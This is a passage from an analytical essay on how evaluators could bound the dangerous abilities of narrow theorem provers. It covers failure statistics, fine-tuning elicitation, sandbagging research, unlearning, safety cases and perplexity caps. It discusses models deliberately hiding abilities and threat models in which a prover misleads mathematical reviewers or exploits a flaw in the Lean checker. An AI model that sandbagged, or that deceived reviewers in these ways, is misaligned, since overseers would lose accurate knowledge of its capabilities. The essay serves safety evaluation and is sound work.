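After 300 straight failures, the upper limit on the true success rate is about 1%, because any higher rate would have made that result less than 5% likely.

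Even a 1% success rate can matter, because people routinely run provers many times on the same problem. At that rate, the probability of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Goedel-Prover-V2's developers allowed up to 8,192 attempts per theorem. The table shows how many consecutive failures testers would need to see to be 95% confident that a given number of later attempts has at most a 5% chance of producing a success.

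| Later attempts | Chance of at least one success at a 1% rate | Failures needed in testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 59 |
| 32 | 28% | about 1,900 |
| 500 | 99.3% | about 29,000 |
| 8,192 | almost 100% | about 480,000 |

The last column is always about 58 times the first. Nobody is likely to run half a million persuasion tests on a prover, especially with human participants.

Extra attempts help only if there is a way to tell which one succeeded. Lean can check proofs with very little compute. But a reviewer would become suspicious long before receiving 500 letters, so a persuader would have to choose the best letter before sending it, and might choose badly. The figures in the table are therefore a worst case for persuasion, but they are realistic for tasks with an automatic check, such as making a program crash.

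The 3/n limit also applies only to the kinds of prompt that the testers sampled. Suppose a prover always succeeds on one prompt in ten and always fails on the rest. Testers who tried ten random prompts 30 times each would have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing 300 failures. If they tried 300 different random prompts once each, they would almost certainly see a success. But if all the prompts share a layout that makes the prover write Lean code, even 300 different prompts may all fail because of the formatting. The limit also doesn't cover users who keep rewording a request until it works, because they aren't sampling at random.

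### Training the model to do its best

Testers can avoid some of the search for the right prompt by fine-tuning the model on the task. Greenblatt and colleagues studied how well this works on models after hiding some of their abilities, so they knew what each model could really do. The main models had about 7 billion parameters, and the tasks included programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining errors in code.

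On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives the model less to learn from than a full answer. Training on one area of mathematics restored the others, and when the researchers had hidden both mathematical and programming ability in one model, demonstrations of one generally helped with the other. But demonstrations from an area where they had hidden nothing did little. If that holds for provers, testers who want an upper limit on persuasion should train the prover on persuasion rather than on a subject it already handles well.

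The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Training a model on answers from a weaker one often left it performing far below its ability, however many answers it was given. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could tell right answers from wrong ones, they used reinforcement learning. This often worked, but it did worse in mathematics, where the model's first attempts were so poor that there was little to reward.

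Good demonstrations of most of these abilities are easy to get. People can write plans and persuasive letters, and a prover's parent model can produce thousands more. If a prover still can't write a sensible letter after training on several hundred good ones, that is fairly strong evidence of a real limit. The evidence is much weaker for abilities that nobody can demonstrate well, which are also among the most worrying. Examples include persuading people better than any human does and finding a flaw in a proof checker that experts have missed.

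Abilities may be harder to elicit from real provers than from these models. The researchers had trained most of their models to be good at the tasks before hiding the ability, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. In experiments with very small models, abilities hidden with more training also took more training to recover. Goedel-Prover-V2 was trained on about 1.8 million formal examples, so a few demonstrations of persuasion might not be enough to overcome the effects of that training.

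*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a more recent study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that training on one correct example restored hidden performance but sometimes raised ordinary models' scores too. So a higher score after training doesn't prove that the model already had the ability.

The difference between revealing a skill through training and teaching one was crucial for the tool calls, but it matters less for an upper limit. Someone misusing a prover gets the same result from the same training either way.

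The limit depends on how much training we allow. Given enough examples, even a model that knows nothing about persuasion might learn it. Evaluators would learn more by fine-tuning the prover on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples and reporting how many it took to reach a level that would cause concern. If 100 were enough, the prover's failure before fine-tuning would offer very little protection. If the prover needed as many examples as a model that had never learned the skill, starting from the prover would give a misuser almost no advantage.

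Research on unlearning gives reason to doubt that proof training erases dangerous knowledge. Unlearning is training intended to make a model forget something specific, such as facts that would help someone build a weapon. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) used the same kind of test as Zheng and colleagues. It fine-tuned models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then tested the models on the rest. For knowledge from pretraining, this recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

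Methods designed to remove knowledge leave much of it behind, so it would be surprising if proof training removed more by accident. It's possible, because proof training can run much longer than unlearning and may slowly erode old abilities. But this erosion is untargeted, so there's no reason to expect it to remove the dangerous knowledge first.

Lee and colleagues, whose bilingual models quickly relearned Korean, found a more reliable way to remove knowledge. They trained a randomly initialized network to imitate a model after unlearning, and the new network learned the behavior without most of the hidden ability. A prover trained this way would have little knowledge beyond what appeared in its training examples. Its training would then be far better evidence of its limits than tests it failed. But developers of recent provers have usually started from pretrained models.

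### A limit borrowed from the parent

The best reply to all these difficulties is to test a different model. Suppose the parent lacks an ability even after serious efforts to bring it out, and proof training didn't teach that ability. Then the prover probably lacks it too. Roughly:

prover's best performance ≤ parent's best performance + the most that proof training could have added

Testing the parent model avoids much of the trouble with testing provers. The parent usually answers in English, people know how to prompt it, and other researchers may have tested it already. A limit for Qwen3-32B would also help with every prover trained from it. Evaluators must still infer inability from failure, but the parent is much easier to test.

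However, an upper limit inferred from the parent model can't be lower than the parent's ability. Qwen3-32B can hold a conversation and argue a case, so this argument gives no reason to think that Goedel-Prover-V2 can't. It can show that the prover is probably no more persuasive than a general model that anyone can already download. That may be all a developer needs to know before releasing a prover, but it doesn't help someone who wants a prover too narrow to manipulate people.

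The argument also depends on how much proof training can add. Huan and colleagues' base model gained more than 50 points on planning questions after training on mathematics alone. Even if that was mostly a change in answer format, its original score would have been much too low as an upper limit. So efforts to bring out the parent's best performance should include fine-tuning, especially if the parent is a raw text predictor.

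Some gains were probably real, such as the habit of backtracking that Ren and colleagues' model seems to have learned from a number game. A gain like this can matter a great deal if the new skill was the only one missing. Suppose the parent completes the three steps of a task with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. If the steps are independent, it completes the whole task 8% of the time. If proof training raises only the last probability, to 0.8, the success rate rises to 65%.

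The borrowed limit should therefore be most reliable for abilities that have little in common with proof, such as comforting someone. It should be least reliable for work such as finding errors in software, where exact reasoning about code is often the hard part. Finding a flaw in Lean's checker is a particularly bad case, since a prover has practiced writing Lean far more than its parent has. Persuading a mathematician that a Lean statement means something it doesn't is in between, because knowledge of Lean could make a false explanation more convincing.

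We could test for such gains by giving the parent and the prover the same fine-tuning on a task and comparing their scores. If the prover scored higher, proof training would probably have added something useful. The parent has to succeed at the task sometimes, since we would learn nothing from two scores of zero. If the two models tied on several moderately difficult tasks, it would be more plausible that proof training added little on harder ones, though the harder tasks could still require a skill that the easier ones don't.

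### Inability arguments in safety cases

Developers who conclude that a model is too weak to cause some harm may want to rely on that conclusion when deciding whether to release it. They could do so in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) describes several kinds of argument that can be used in a safety case. The simplest is an inability argument, that the system couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting. Other arguments allow for the possibility that the system is capable of the harm, and rely on safeguards or on its good behavior.

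*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out what an inability argument about cyberattacks would need. It starts with the ways harm could happen, chooses proxy tasks for each, fixes the test conditions, and connects the results to the main claim. For a prover, the harm might be that a reviewer accepts a theorem that doesn't mean what its English description says. The task could be the experiment with mathematicians suggested earlier, and the conditions might include fine-tuning on good explanations and choosing the best of 12 replies. A critic could then object to any of these choices, which is easier than arguing about whether the prover is "narrow".

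Testing an easier skill that the harmful task requires can strengthen an inability argument. If a prover can't keep track of a two-turn conversation even after fine-tuning, it is very unlikely to manage a long campaign of manipulation. Failing the easier test leaves a margin for error, because the model would have to improve a lot before it became dangerous.

Failing an easier task rules out a harm only if the harm requires the ability to do that task. For example, a prover that cannot describe Lean statements accurately could still write a fluent description that is wrong by accident and leads a reviewer to accept the wrong theorem. A safety case based on that inability would not rule out this harm.

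The same test results can support a much stronger claim about a prover kept on a company's own servers than about one whose weights are published. A company that hosts the prover itself can refuse to fine-tune it, cap the number of attempts and send its output only to the proof checker. These restrictions help make the assumption about later improvements true, although the company's argument then depends on safeguards as well as on the prover's weakness. A company that publishes the weights can't stop anyone from adding training, tools or a second model. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that elicitation by fine-tuning doesn't estimate what a model could do with tools, inside an agent or after a very large training run. An inability argument for a published prover has to cover all of these possibilities.

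The argument can also go out of date. A company can repeat its tests when a better elicitation method appears and withdraw the model from its own servers if the results are bad, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. An open release therefore needs a wider margin between what the prover did in testing and what would be dangerous.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Testing every ability separately takes a lot of work, so it would help if a single number could set a limit on all of them. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using one number for a related purpose. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is usually reported as a logarithm, also called the loss:

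log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ ln(probability the model gave to each actual token)

The sum runs over the N tokens in a test text, and a lower perplexity is better. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 1/4, its log-perplexity would be ln 4, or about 1.39, and its perplexity would be 4, which is the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely options.

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on internal code that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) puts the decline at about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and 0.156 a year since then. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits based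 on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan values loss as a research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but objects to basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so it misses everything the model gains afterwards. The table gives the OpenAI examples from Kaplan's reply, as Faisal (2026) reports them in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The capability score comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

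| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores span 22 points. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower limit on what a model can do but not an upper one. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes a similar point about GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart but differ little in perplexity.

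These figures also show why it is risky to take an upper limit from a parent model. Training after pretraining can evidently add a great deal, even when the underlying text predictor has barely improved. But OpenAI presumably trained its reasoning models on many subjects, including some that the index measures, so we can't infer from these figures how much training on proofs alone would improve other abilities.

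Perplexity still predicts general capability well when combined with a model's release date. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the base models of 19 open reasoning models on the same texts and fitted a simple equation:

capability score = a + b · (log-perplexity) + c · (release date)

The equation explained 90% of the variation in scores. It also implied that scores at a given perplexity rose 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. Any ceiling based on perplexity would therefore rise over time. Ivanov estimates that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if the result carries over to the leading closed models.

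Such a cap might still be worthwhile for slowing AI down. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support one in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, although they prefer other proposals and think companies could game the measure. They suggest that auditors might have to train a model to find out whether its developer had obscured some of its abilities, so even a limit on one simple number could depend on good elicitation.

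A more basic problem for provers is that pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of later proof training. Goedel-Prover-V2 and Qwen3-32B share their pretraining, so they have the same pretraining loss, regardless of whether proof training weakened or improved Goedel-Prover-V2's abilities outside mathematics.

We could instead measure the finished prover's perplexity on ordinary text, but a worse score might only mean that the model had come to expect Lean. The average could also hide a large change in one ability. A change in loss of 0.3 is larger than OpenAI's entire improvement since GPT-3.5. But if the prover's loss rose by 0.3 on persuasive writing, and persuasive writing made up 1% of the test text, this would raise the overall loss by only 0.003.

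Kaplan instead proposes tracking an overall capability score after all training, along with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. An overall score works best when a model's abilities rise and fall together, as they tend to in general models. Proof training can break that pattern. It seems to have done so in *MathAdv*, where one informal skill improved and another got worse, so an average of the two would have hidden much of the change.

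Perplexity could still help developers choose a parent model. Many possible parents have public weights, so anyone can measure their perplexity on the same text, as Ivanov did, instead of relying on company figures that use different data and units. A prover trained from a parent with a much higher loss would probably have less recoverable general ability. This would be only a rough guide, but it costs far less than a persuasion experiment, and developers could use it before training a prover.
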